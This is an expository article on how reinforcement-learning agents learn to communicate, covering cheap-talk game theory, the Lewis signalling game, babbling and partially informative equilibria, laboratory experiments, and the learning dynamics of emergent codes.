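# Learning to signal and to act at the same time in multi-agent reinforcement learning

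## Learning to signal and to act at the same time

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes something about its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations, usually by giving each action a probability. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this in the same environment, and each agent's reward depends on what all of them do. Often no agent can observe the whole environment. For example, a warehouse robot may detect only what is in its own aisle. Exchanging messages could then help, provided that the agents learn how to use them.

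*Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) describes the usual experiment. The agents start without any pretraining and can pass symbols to one another during a task, but the symbols start with no prescribed meaning. If training goes well, the agents settle on useful meanings, which researchers call emergent communication. Quite often, though, the agents end up ignoring the channel. Much of the difficulty comes from having to learn to signal and to act at the same time, since a good way of signalling depends on how the agents act, and a good way of acting depends on what the signals mean.

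### Two policies and one reward

Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) built a small task for *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*. Two agents move on a six-by-six grid with two goals, and they succeed when each occupies a different goal. At every step, each agent stays put or moves one cell. It also sends a single bit, 0 or 1, which has no preset meaning and reaches its teammate one step later. The team earns 1 for success, loses 0.10 if both agents land on the same goal, and loses 0.01 for every step.

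*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes environment actions, which directly affect the environment and the rewards, from messages, which other agents observe but which don't otherwise affect the environment. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) gives each agent an *action policy*, which selects what it does, and a *message policy*, which selects what it sends. Both can depend on everything the agent has observed so far, including incoming messages. In a cooperative task, both are trained to maximize the team's expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less. Joint training means that this one task reward updates both policies during the same run, with no separate score for good messages.

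Economists call messages of this sort *cheap talk*, which *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Costless means that sending a message has no direct effect on anyone's reward. Nonbinding means that an agent that has announced the left goal can still walk to the right one. Nonverifiable means that the listener (the agent that receives the message) cannot check it. Farrell and Rabin argue that such messages can still matter, because people respond to talk and their responses affect payoffs. If a misled listener would make a mistake that also hurts the speaker, the speaker has a reason to be informative.

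*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a cheap-talk channel as a second output of a learning agent, which the other agents observe but which no term of the reward depends on. A speaker can therefore learn about its messages only through the listener's behaviour.

### Talking about observations and talking about intentions

The bit in the grid task could convey either a private observation or the speaker's *intention*, the action it is about to take. In one version, each agent sees only what lies within three cells of it, so an agent that has found a goal could use the bit to report it. In another version, both agents see the whole grid. Neither can tell the other anything new about the goals, but each would still benefit from knowing which goal the other is heading for. Hill and colleagues suggest that the two values of the bit might come to stand for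 the two targets, and the message would then convey an intention. Economists also distinguish these two kinds of message. Blume, Lai and Lim, for instance, survey laboratory experiments on private information and leave the communication of intentions to other surveys.

Observations are easier to signal about because the environment determines the fact before the speaker chooses a message, and later training does not change that fact. Once a listener has learned which message goes with which fact, that mapping remains correct as long as the speaker keeps the same code.

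When a message signals an intention, it refers to an output of the speaker's action policy, which is also still changing. Early in training, an agent might emit 0 whenever it is about to move left. Some updates later, it may move right in the same situations but still emit 0. The message then has a different meaning even though the message policy has not changed, and a listener that responds as it learned to will walk into its teammate's goal. The speaker's best target also depends on where the listener will go, which may in turn depend on the message. A smaller complication in the grid task is that the bit arrives one step late, after the move that accompanied it, so only a plan that lasts several steps is worth announcing.

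Part of this difficulty exists even for rational people who share a language. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Susan tells Roberto which restaurant she is going to, and he would like to join her. He can ask whether she would want him to believe this if it were true, and if it were false, as he could with any private fact. Because she is announcing a plan, he also has to ask whether she would still have a reason to go there once he believed her. Farrell and Rabin call a message that passes this test self-committing. Learning agents face the same test, but their incentives change as their policies change.

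### The Lewis signalling game

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis described a game that removes intentions but keeps the rest of the problem. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) gives the general rules. The smallest version has two states, two messages and two actions. Chance picks state A or B, here with equal probability. The speaker observes the state and sends X or Y. The listener observes only the message and chooses between two actions, one of which is right for A and the other for B. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the action matches the state and 0 if it does not. This is about as simple as joint training can get, because the speaker has only a message policy and the listener has only an action policy.

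Each agent has four deterministic policies, which makes sixteen pairs. Their average rewards are easy to work out:

| Speaker's policy | Listener: A on X, B on Y | Listener: B on X, A on Y | Listener: always A | Listener: always B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X in state A, Y in state B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y in state A, X in state B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

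The two cells with a 1 are the perfect codes. X stands for A and Y for B in one code, and the reverse in the other. Neither code has an advantage in the game, and the meaning of a signal is, as Skyrms puts it, purely conventional. The zeros arise when a speaker with one code is paired with a listener with the other. Garrido-Merchán expects this kind of mismatch between agents from separate training runs, since the agents in each run have to settle on their own code.

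The agents are *babbling* in the four cells in the bottom right corner. The message has no connection with the state, and the listener ignores it. (A speaker that tosses a coin between X and Y babbles just as much as one that always sends X.) The pair scores 0.5, the same as the listener would get by guessing without a channel. Moving along the row or column from any of these cells leads to another 0.5, so neither agent can gain by changing only its own policy, and each cell is an equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin point out that cheap-talk games always have a babbling equilibrium, however well the two sides' interests agree. Garrido-Merchán infers that a training run that ends with the channel carrying no information has converged, but to the wrong equilibrium.

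### Why useful messages are hard to find

Untrained agents behave more or less at random, so they start close to babbling. As *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (Cope and McBurney, 2024) describes, the speaker's early messages are independent of the state, so the listener can't improve its guesses by attending to them. The listener's early actions are also independent of the message, so the speaker gets the same average reward whatever it sends. The *joint exploration problem* is that sending informative messages and attending to them increase reward only when they happen together.

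Experimenting at the same time is only limited help to the agents in escaping, as the table shows. If each switches to a randomly chosen informative policy, they get 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so the average is still 0.5. *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication* (2006) makes a similar point about a slightly different game, where the shared gain is the product of how much the speaker's signals differ between states and how much the listener's responses differ between signals, and so is zero if either factor is zero.

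Real learners are never exactly at a babbling equilibrium, and a slight accidental correlation in one agent's behavior gives the other something to learn from. Eccles and colleagues find that this argument fails in some tasks. If one action is clearly best without any messages, a listener does better to keep ignoring a speaker that is only faintly informative. Even where the argument holds, learning can be slow, because the reward gradient for each policy is very small near babbling.

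Once useful messages do appear, the agents face a separate problem of *credit assignment*, which is working out which earlier message or action deserves credit for a reward. A successful run on the six-by-six grid with full visibility takes a little over four steps on average. Four steps contain eight moves and eight messages, and one success bonus covers all sixteen. The bonus is the same whether a helpful bit from one agent or a lucky move by the other led to success. Credit is harder to assign to messages than to moves, because a message affects the reward only through what the listener does next, and the listener's own randomness obscures that effect.

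The two problems can occur separately. In *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026), several speakers with different views of a scene send messages to a listener, and the score the listener gives the correct answer is the speakers' reward. The listener used for scoring is frozen and already responds to messages, so the speakers do not have to wait for it to start listening, but the training method still has to determine which speaker earned the score. The paper compares team-wide credit with credit corrected for how the score changes when one speaker's message is removed or replaced.

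### Positive signalling and positive listening

In the Lewis game, a pair of agents can average a reward above 0.5 only if information gets through, so the reward is enough to reveal communication. It is no longer enough when agents also act on their environment, because one team may outscore another just by having better action policies. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) adds that the extra network capacity that comes with a channel can help learning even without communication.

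Lowe and colleagues therefore look for two properties. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages depend statistically on its observations or its actions. It shows *positive listening* if at least one message from another agent makes it behave differently than a blank message would. Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that both definitions are loose. Most agents with a communication channel will meet them to some degree, so it is more useful to ask how strongly they do.

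Communication requires both properties. A speaker can signal clearly to a listener that ignores it, as Lowe and colleagues found in trained agents. If the speaker sends only noise, a listener that reacts to every symbol just behaves more erratically. Even both properties together do not guarantee success. In the table cells with a 0, the message identifies the state perfectly and the listener follows it perfectly, but they are wrong every time.

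It is also easy to misjudge whether an agent uses the messages it receives. In the grid task with full visibility, Hill and colleagues found that one agent moved up 13.54% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.53% of the time after a 1. This difference may not be a response to the message, because both agents could see the whole grid and the positions of the goals may have influenced both the bit and the move. A better test is to change the message and keep everything else the same. When Hill and colleagues replaced every bit with a 0, the success rate fell from 89.4% to 88.6%. They take the drop as confirmation that the agents used their messages, but a drop of only 0.8 percentage points suggests that the messages contributed very little to the task.

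### What agents may share during training

How hard these problems are depends on what the agents can pass to one another while they learn. *Independent learners* each update from their own experience and treat the other agents as part of the environment. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang note in *Independent learning in stochastic games* that the classical framework of reinforcement learning assumes a stationary environment, one whose rules stay fixed, and does not account for other agents that adapt. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct while their policies are frozen, but not while everyone is learning. The listener is the only part of the environment that a speaker's message can affect, so the assumption fails for the part that the speaker needs to be stationary.

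Other methods relax the separation during training. With a *differentiable channel*, the listener's error gradient (the direction in which its inputs would have to change to reduce its error) flows back into the speaker's network. The speaker can use this gradient to work out how to change its message, whereas a reward only measures how well the whole attempt went. Lazaridou and Baroni observe that this in effect turns the agents into a single large network. A less drastic option is a centralised critic, a component that uses information from all the agents to help train them. Eccles and colleagues grant that such critics make learning more stable, but doubt that they scale well. Cope and McBurney show that even an optimiser that controls both agents can get stuck on a solution without communication if the first, poor attempts at signalling earn less reward than not signalling.

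### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Equilibrium theory can rule out some codes, because training is unlikely to preserve a code that the speaker or listener would gain by abandoning, whatever the network's architecture. But the Lewis game has both good and bad equilibria, and identifying them does not establish how likely training is to reach each one.

That requires a theory of how policies change. Lewis assumed rational players with common knowledge of the situation; *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts how Skyrms replaced these assumptions with natural selection or simple forms of learning. One can then calculate where learners will end up from a given start, at least in small games, but the models simplify a good deal. In replicator dynamics, a standard model, successful strategies spread through a population. *Maynard Smith revisited* points out that the modeller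 has to list these strategies beforehand, so no new one can appear.

Simulations with simple learners are useful when the calculations become too hard. They show how often runs find a code, but only for the games and settings tested. Neural-network experiments can show whether the same obstacles arise with images, long tasks and policies that share a network. Failures in these experiments are harder to interpret, because they may come from the network's design or a badly chosen training setting rather than the problem itself.

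Unlike agents that must learn to signal, language models share a language before the first round. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models submitted claims on a limited supply, either after a conversation or without one. Under competitive conditions, the conversation raised their joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2%. This is good evidence that a ready-made language helps such agents, but other methods are needed to study how agents without one would develop it.

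## What game theory says about when messages can carry information

The test from the Lewis game applies to any game with a message channel. A pattern of speaking and responding is a Nash equilibrium if no agent could gain by changing only its own policy. In the Lewis game, the agents always want the same thing. In games where they don't, the test also rules out some patterns in which messages carry information.

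### Why babbling is always an equilibrium

The four babbling cells in the Lewis game's table are equilibria because the speaker has no reason to make messages depend on anything if the listener ignores them, and the listener loses nothing by ignoring messages that depend on nothing. This reasoning applies beyond the Lewis game, even when the two agents want opposite things.

We also have to specify what the listener would do after a message that the speaker never sends. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the professor has the listener treat an unexpected message exactly like an expected one, so the speaker gains nothing by sending it. This works only because messages are free. If employers treated people who skipped college exactly like graduates, students would skip college to save the cost.

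Theorists have proposed many extra conditions for discarding implausible equilibria, but Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, find that the standard ones do not rule out babbling in cheap-talk games. Farrell and Rabin reject babbling for a different reason, which is that people who share a language start from the usual meaning of a word and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. If a job applicant with no such reason says "my ability is high", babbling can continue only if the employer misunderstands plain English. This argument is convincing for people, but agents whose only symbols are 0 and 1 have no usual meanings to start from, so babbling is a sensible pattern for them.

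### Observations when interests partly conflict

Whether an informative pattern of messages is also an equilibrium depends on the agents' interests. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and a firm must give her either a demanding or an undemanding job. If she is happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to mislead the firm. If she wants the demanding job regardless, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way, and the firm will learn nothing from it.

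*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies the cases in between. In the standard textbook version, chance draws a state *t* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The speaker observes *t* and sends a message. The listener sees only the message and chooses a number *a*. The listener loses (*a* − *t*)², so it wants *a* to equal *t*. The speaker loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)², so it wants *a* to equal *t* + *b*. Both agents know the conflict parameter *b*, which is the distance between the values of *a* they want.

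Complete honesty cannot last here. If the listener took reports at face value, the speaker would report *t* + *b* and get exactly what it wants. If the listener subtracted something to correct for this, the speaker would add it back. Talk can still be useful, because, as Farrell and Rabin point out, a message can be meaningful without being precise. If the listener has only a few possible responses, the next one up may overshoot what the speaker wants by so much that the speaker prefers to be honest.

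Sobel and Crawford showed that every equilibrium works this way. The speaker divides the range of states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains *t*. (The original proof that such equilibria exist contained some incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, supplied a correct proof, and the theorem stands.)

The lengths of the intervals follow from what each agent wants. Take two neighbouring intervals, one from *p* to *q* and the next from *q* to *r*. After hearing which interval contains *t*, the listener does best to choose the midpoint, so its two responses are (*p* + *q*)/2 and (*q* + *r*)/2. A speaker just below the boundary *q* must prefer the lower response, and a speaker just above it must prefer the higher one. A speaker exactly at *q* must therefore be indifferent, which means that the outcome it wants, *q*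 + *b*, lies halfway between the two responses:

*q* + *b* = (*p* + 2*q* + *r*)/4

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

*r* − *q* = (*q* − *p*) + 4*b*

Each interval is longer than the one before it by 4*b*, so messages about high states are vaguer. This vagueness deters exaggeration, because a speaker that overstates *t* gets a response well above what it wanted.

The same rule limits the number of intervals. If there are *N* of them and the first has length *L*, the lengths are *L*, *L* + 4*b*, *L* + 8*b* and so on. They must add up to 1, so

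*NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

The first interval needs a positive length, and that is possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1.

With *b* = 0.1, two intervals give 0.4, which is allowed, but three give 1.2, which is too large. The first interval then has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3, so the speaker reports only whether *t* is below or above 0.3, and the listener responds with 0.15 or 0.65. At *t* = 0.3, the speaker wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses. At *t* = 0.35, it wants 0.45, which is 0.2 from the higher response and 0.3 from the lower one, so the speaker sends the higher message.

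A split at 0.5 would not hold, because the listener would respond with 0.25 or 0.75, and every speaker with *t* above 0.4 would then prefer the higher message. Once the listener adjusted its responses, the boundary would fall again, to 0.35, and it would keep falling towards 0.3.

The table gives the most informative equilibrium for several values of *b*. The listener's average loss would be zero if it always knew *t*.

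| Conflict parameter *b* | Most intervals possible | Boundaries | Listener's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | six, from 0.023 to 0.737 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

As *b* approaches 1/4, the length of the lower of the two intervals shrinks to zero. Once *b* reaches 1/4, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information, even though both agents still agree that a higher state calls for a higher action.

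When *b* is below 1/4, babbling is still an equilibrium, and so is every code coarser than the finest one. With *b* = 0.05, for example, the agents could also settle on two intervals split at 0.4. Both agents do best on average with the finest code, which is why Sobel and Crawford favoured it. Other theorists wanted a stricter rule for choosing an equilibrium but did not agree on one. According to Blume and colleagues, whenever this model has an informative equilibrium, none of its equilibria meet Farrell's criterion, while a later criterion by Chen, Kartik and Sobel generally selects the most informative one.

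Garrido-Merchán treats the bound on *N* as a hard limit for learning agents, whatever their network architecture. A wider channel does not help, because the bound does not depend on how many messages are available. But the bound applies only at equilibrium, when a single speaker sends one message over a reliable channel. Blume and colleagues review several ways around it. Two speakers who know the same fact can sometimes reveal it completely, because the listener can punish them when their reports disagree. For *b* below 1/8, a two-round conversation can transmit more information than a single message.

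Even an unreliable channel can help. Blume and colleagues adapt an example from the game theorist Roger Myerson with two equally likely states. In state 1, both agents earn 3 if the listener takes action 1. In state 2, the listener would earn 3 from action 2, but the speaker would lose 1. The speaker would rather have the listener believe it is state 1 and take action 1, which earns the speaker 1. A third, safe action earns both agents 2 in either state. With a reliable channel, the speaker's messages carry no information, and the listener always takes the safe action.

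Now suppose the speaker's only message is a pigeon that gets lost half the time. The speaker sends it in state 1 and not in state 2. If the pigeon arrives, the listener takes action 1. If it doesn't, the probability of state 2 is two-thirds, so the safe action is as good as any other. In state 1 the speaker averages 2.5 by sending the pigeon, compared with 2 by staying silent. In state 2 it gets 2 by staying silent and would average 1.5 by sending the pigeon. The chance of loss protects the speaker in state 2, because the listener can no longer be sure of the state when no pigeon arrives.

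### Messages about intentions

Farrell and Rabin's two questions from the restaurant example apply when a speaker announces its next action. The announcement is *self-committing* if the speaker would still want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true.

Susan's announcement has both properties. She and Roberto each earn 3 from eating together at any of three good restaurants and nothing from eating at different ones, so she wants to go where he expects her and would gain nothing by sending him elsewhere. If both people talk at once, they can still name different places, though in a game like this another round of talk can help them settle on one.

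The prisoner's dilemma, which Farrell and Rabin present as a joint project, is the opposite case. Each partner earns 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner earns 5 and the other earns 8. Each partner therefore earns more by slacking, whatever the other does. A promise to work hard is not self-committing, because the speaker would still rather slack if the other believed it. It is not self-signalling either, because a speaker who plans to slack also benefits if the other works hard.

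The game theorist Robert Aumann described a harder case in 1990, using a version of the stag hunt. Artemis and Calliope each choose between hunting stag, which takes two people, and hunting rabbits, which one person can do alone. In the table, Artemis's payoff comes first.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

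Hunting stag together is an equilibrium, and so is hunting rabbits together. The stag equilibrium has the higher payoff, but hunting stag is risky because it is the better choice only if the other hunter does the same with a probability above 7/8. The message "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing because, if Calliope believes it, Artemis gets 9 by hunting stag and 8 by hunting rabbits. But it is not self-signalling. If Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she gets 8 when Calliope hunts stag and only 7 when Calliope also hunts rabbits. Artemis therefore wants Calliope to hunt stag whatever her own plan is, and would send the same message either way. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

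Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has force but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on stag. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) collects further replies. Farrell argued in 1988 that it matters whether the speaker decides on an action before or after choosing the message. If Artemis has already settled on rabbits, her announcement can only be self-serving. If she speaks first and decides afterwards, she has to consider how Calliope will respond, and stag is her best choice if she expects Calliope to believe her. Blume argued in 1998 that one-way talk can work when the better equilibrium is not too risky.

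### What people do in the laboratory

Charness tested Aumann's argument on students in Barcelona, who played ten rounds with changing partners. The payoffs were in the same proportions as 9, 8 and 7, and the lone stag hunter's payoff varied between versions of the game, with 0 as the lowest. In each pair, one player marked on a slip of paper which of two neutrally labelled actions they intended to take. After an announcement equivalent to "stag", 94% of listeners and 94% of speakers chose stag, and both did in 90% of those pairs. Without messages, people chose stag only 35% of the time, and both players did in 19% of pairs. Success hardly varied with the risk, although Blume's argument suggests it would.

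In another condition the speaker had to choose an action before writing the message, and the listener knew this. After a stag announcement, both players chose stag in only 46% of pairs, and behaviour varied so much between groups that Charness could not statistically distinguish the results from those without messages. The payoffs were the same in both conditions, so payoffs alone cannot determine whether people believe an announcement. Payoffs were decisive in the prisoner's dilemma, where speakers promised to cooperate 80% of the time but 90% of all choices were defections.

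Results from two-way talk fit Aumann's argument better. Charness reports an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) in which both players of a stag hunt made announcements at the same time. They announced stag 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, up from 19% without messages. After both players had announced stag, half of their choices were stag. In a similar game where a player who plays safe earns the same whatever the other does, 96% were. The difference supports Aumann's point that an announcement is less credible when the speaker would make it whatever they planned to do.

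Among experiments on messages about observations, those closest to the problem of untrained agents give people symbols that have no meaning at the start. Blume and colleagues describe one from 1998 that used a Lewis game with two states. In each session, six speakers and six listeners met in random pairs for twenty rounds, and everyone could see which messages all the speakers had sent in each state. Pairs succeeded 48% of the time in the first round, about what guessing would give, and 95% of the time in the last. In a later experiment by Bruner and others, players were told only what had happened in their own pair, and the success rate after sixty rounds was about 80%. Results were worse in harder games. With three states, only three of ten sessions arrived at a full code, and when one of two states was much more common than the other, four of eight sessions did not reach one.

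When interests conflict, people also tend to reveal more than equilibrium theory allows. Blume and colleagues call this over-communication a persistent theme of the experiments. In one game with the same incentives as the pigeon example but a reliable channel, speakers in state 1 kept successfully identifying themselves, which no equilibrium permits. One likely reason is that people lie less than would benefit them, as Farrell and Rabin also note. An agent that learns only from reward has no reluctance to lie, so these results are weak evidence about what it would do.

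### How unused messages can upset a bad equilibrium

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which successful strategies spread. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a small group of mutants with a different strategy cannot spread. This requirement is stricter than equilibrium, and cheap talk can prevent inefficient patterns of play from meeting it.

Arthur Robson made the argument in 1990 in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, which calls the mechanism a "secret handshake". In a population where everyone hunts rabbits, each hunter earns 7. A mutant that always hunted stag would earn 0 from nearly every encounter and die out. A mutant does better if it sends a signal nobody else uses, hunts stag with partners that send the same signal, and hunts rabbits with everyone else. It earns 9 with other mutants and 7 with ordinary rabbit hunters, who also earn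 7. If mutants make up 1% of the population, they average 7.02, so they spread.

An obvious threat is an impostor that sends the signal and then hunts rabbits. It earns 8 from a genuine signaller, less than the 9 that genuine signallers each earn from one another. Genuine signallers therefore earn more on average than impostors as long as they outnumber them by more than seven to one. The handshake isn't protected in this way in the prisoner's dilemma, where an impostor earns 8 from a genuine cooperator and another genuine cooperator would earn only 7. Robson's argument concerns games with several stable outcomes, some better than others, and the prisoner's dilemma has only one.

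A related result applies to messages about observations. Blume and colleagues report that Karl Wärneryd showed that only efficient equilibria are evolutionarily stable in simple games of common interest, such as the Lewis game. The smallest Lewis game shows why babbling is not stable. Suppose all speakers send X and all listeners choose A. Nobody sends Y, so listeners lose nothing if their response to it changes by chance. If one listener in ten comes to respond to Y with B, a speaker that sends Y in state B and X in state A averages 0.55, while the others still average 0.5. Such speakers become more common, and listeners who respond to Y with B then score higher than those who don't.

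The two arguments rely on different chance events. Robson's mutants need a signal that ordinary members of the population do not send. If rabbit hunters already sent every available message at random, the mutants could not recognise one another. Robson's mutant also starts with both the signal and the matching response, a combination that the joint exploration problem makes hard to find. In the Lewis game, the signal and the response can appear one after the other, but the stability argument does not establish how long the listeners' responses would take to drift far enough, or whether a particular learning rule would let them drift at all.

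Stability arguments and equilibrium analysis can identify patterns that could last, but not which of them learners will reach. Learners may not reach any equilibrium in the time they have. In the experiments by Bruner and others, many groups ended with codes that conveyed some information but matched none of the game's equilibria.

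## Mathematical analysis of the learning process

Learners start close to babbling, but their random initial policies slightly favor one code over the other. In small games, a little algebra is enough to determine whether reward strengthens or removes this bias.

### How a weak signal grows

Take the Lewis game with two equally likely states, and choose one of its two perfect codes as a reference. Suppose the speaker follows this code with probability 1/2 + *e* in each state, and the listener follows it with probability 1/2 + *d* after each message. If *e* and *d* are both 0, the agents are babbling. If both are 1/2, they use the code perfectly. Negative values mean that they lean towards the opposite code. The pair succeeds when both agents follow the code or both depart from it, so the expected reward is

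(1/2 + *e*)(1/2 + *d*) + (1/2 − *e*)(1/2 − *d*) = 1/2 + 2*ed*

Gradient-based learning changes each policy in proportion to the slope of the reward with respect to that policy. The slope is 2*d* for the speaker and 2*e* for the listener. Each agent's incentive to improve therefore depends entirely on the other's progress, which is the joint exploration problem.

Suppose *e* is 0.02 and *d* is 0. The reward is exactly 1/2, and the speaker's slope is 0. The listener's slope is 0.04, so it starts to follow the code, which makes the speaker's slope positive too. Adding the two slopes shows that *e* + *d*, the lean the agents share, grows exponentially, at a rate of 2 times its own size. Subtracting them shows that *e* − *d*, their disagreement, shrinks at the same rate.

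Mathematicians call a point like this a saddle point, because the reward rises from it in one direction and falls in another. Only learners that start with *e* exactly equal to −*d* would slide into babbling, and the slightest disturbance would save them. (A neural network adjusts these probabilities indirectly, which changes the speed of learning near babbling but not which way it goes.)

Learning starts slowly. At *e* = *d* = 0.01, the pair succeeds 50.02% of the time, and the slopes are a fiftieth of their size when the code is nearly perfect. But the growth is exponential, so a pair that starts a hundred times closer to babbling than this needs only a little over twice as long to reach a perfect code, provided that it can measure the slopes exactly.

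Designers often add an *entropy bonus*, a small reward for random behaviour that keeps agents exploring. Give both policies a bonus of weight *w*, with entropy in natural units. For a choice with probabilities 1/2 + *e* and 1/2 − *e*, the entropy is close to ln 2 − 2*e*² when *e* is small, so the bonus pulls *e* back towards 0 with a slope of −4*we*. The two slopes become

speaker: 2*d* − 4*we*

listener: 2*e* − 4*wd*

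and their sum shows that *e* + *d* now grows at a rate of 2 − 4*w*. Above *w* = 1/2 the rate is negative. Babbling is then stable, and every signal fades, however strong it was at the start.

An entropy weight of 1/2 would be large for a task in which success gives a reward of 1, but the threshold depends on how much reward the messages can add. If a correct match gives a reward of *r*, the growth rate is 2*r* − 4*w* and the threshold is *r*/2. In a long task where a correct match adds only 0.01 to the reward, an entropy weight of 0.01 is twice the threshold, although it may not harm the action policy. The bonus also limits accuracy below the threshold. With *r* = 1 and *w* = 0.4, the agents leave babbling, but each settles at an accuracy of about 86%, and the pair succeeds only 75% of the time.

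Smaller amounts of randomness do little damage in this game. In *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008) added random mutation to replicator dynamics, and they suggest interpreting it as experimentation or mistakes outside biology. Mathematically, mutation resembles an entropy bonus, since it adds to the average payoff a term that favours keeping every strategy in use. They proved that, with two equally likely states and a low mutation rate, almost every starting point leads to a nearly perfect code.

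### When one state is much more likely

Now let state A occur 90% of the time. A listener that always chooses A succeeds 90% of the time without any messages. Suppose the speaker is equally accurate in both states, sending X in A and Y in B with probability *a*. Should the listener ever answer Y with B? It gains when the state really is B, which happens together with Y with probability 0.1*a*, and loses when the speaker has sent Y by mistake in A, which happens with probability 0.9(1 − *a*). The difference is

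0.1*a* − 0.9(1 − *a*) = *a* − 0.9

so responding pays only if the speaker is more than 90% accurate. At 80% accuracy, a Y still leaves a 69% chance that the state is A. A listener that followed the code would succeed 80% of the time, which is worse than ignoring it.

A new signal is much harder to establish here than in the balanced game, where a babbling speaker gave the listener no incentive to respond or to ignore it. In this game, the listener's slope at babbling (*a* = 0.5) is −0.4, so training drives it to stop answering Y with B. Once it has stopped, the speaker's signals no longer affect the reward, so the speaker stops improving too. The calculation accounts for the failure that Eccles and colleagues found in tasks with one clearly best action.

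The 90% figure assumes equal accuracy in both states. More generally, Y has to be at least nine times as likely in B as in A. A speaker could meet that condition by sending Y in only 20% of B states, as long as it sent Y in fewer than about 2.2% of A states. A symbol is therefore easier to establish if the speaker rarely sends it in the wrong state, but an untrained speaker sends every symbol in both states.

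Hofbauer and Huttegger found the same boundary in a version of the game that leaves out redundant strategies. When the listeners all choose A, the population is at an equilibrium as long as the speakers' accuracy is between 10% and 90%, and without mutation a sizeable set of starting points leads to these equilibria. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* explains that the population stays there because a newcomer that follows a code does worse whenever it meets an agent whose messages mean nothing. If that agent sent messages at random, the newcomer would succeed half the time instead of 90% of the time.

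With mutation, if the likelier state has probability *p*, ignoring messages remains stable only when the listeners' mutation rate is below (2*p* − 1)² times the speakers', or 0.64 times for *p* = 0.9. Otherwise, almost every starting point leads to a nearly perfect code. This is plausibly because listeners who occasionally try B after Y give speakers something to learn from, whereas speakers' mistakes only blur the message. Equal mutation rates are enough for agents to learn to communicate in the lopsided game, at least in the long run, though it remains difficult.

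### Messages about intentions compete with habits

In the Lewis game, the state stays unpredictable however well the agents learn. An intention need not. Suppose two agents each choose left or right and earn 1 if they make the same choice. One of them first sends a 0 or a 1, each half the time. Its probability of going left is 1/2 + *p* + *e* after a 0 and 1/2 + *p* − *e* after a 1. Here *p* is a fixed leaning towards left, whatever the message, and *e* is the part of its behaviour that the message predicts. The listener's probabilities are 1/2 + *q* + *d* and 1/2 + *q* − *d*. Averaging over the two messages gives an expected reward of

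1/2 + 2(*pq* + *ed*)

The product *ed* is the earlier signalling term. The product *pq* is the reward from a shared habit, such as both agents always going left, which requires no communication. Both terms start near zero and grow in the same way and at the same rate. They also limit each other's growth, because a probability can't exceed 1, so *p* and *e* can't add up to more than 1/2. If the agents start with a stronger lean towards a common habit than towards a common code, the habit will tend to reach this limit first.

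A complete habit (*p* = *q* = 1/2) and a complete code (*e* = *d* = 1/2) both earn 1, so the agents lose no reward by learning the habit instead of the code. An entropy bonus on the action policies doesn't favour the code either, since near the starting point it slows both by the same amount. In the grid task of Hill and colleagues, the agents had to choose different goals. This only reverses a sign in the reward, which becomes 1/2 − 2(*pq* + *ed*), and the habit is for one agent to take one goal and its teammate the other. Fixed divisions of the goals are a likely reason why blanking the messages in that task reduced performance so little.

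A message can reveal an agent's intended action only if that action is still uncertain. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, so it cannot exceed the initial uncertainty. If an agent goes left 95% of the time, its action has an entropy of 0.29 bits, and even a perfect announcement conveys no more than that. If the agent always goes left, the limit is zero. Learning to act well can therefore remove the uncertainty about intentions that messages might have resolved, which never happens with a private observation.

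A code for signaling intentions helps only when the agents can't coordinate well by habit alone, for instance when the best action depends on something one agent can't see, or when the agents keep meeting new partners with different habits.

### Noisy credit and moving targets

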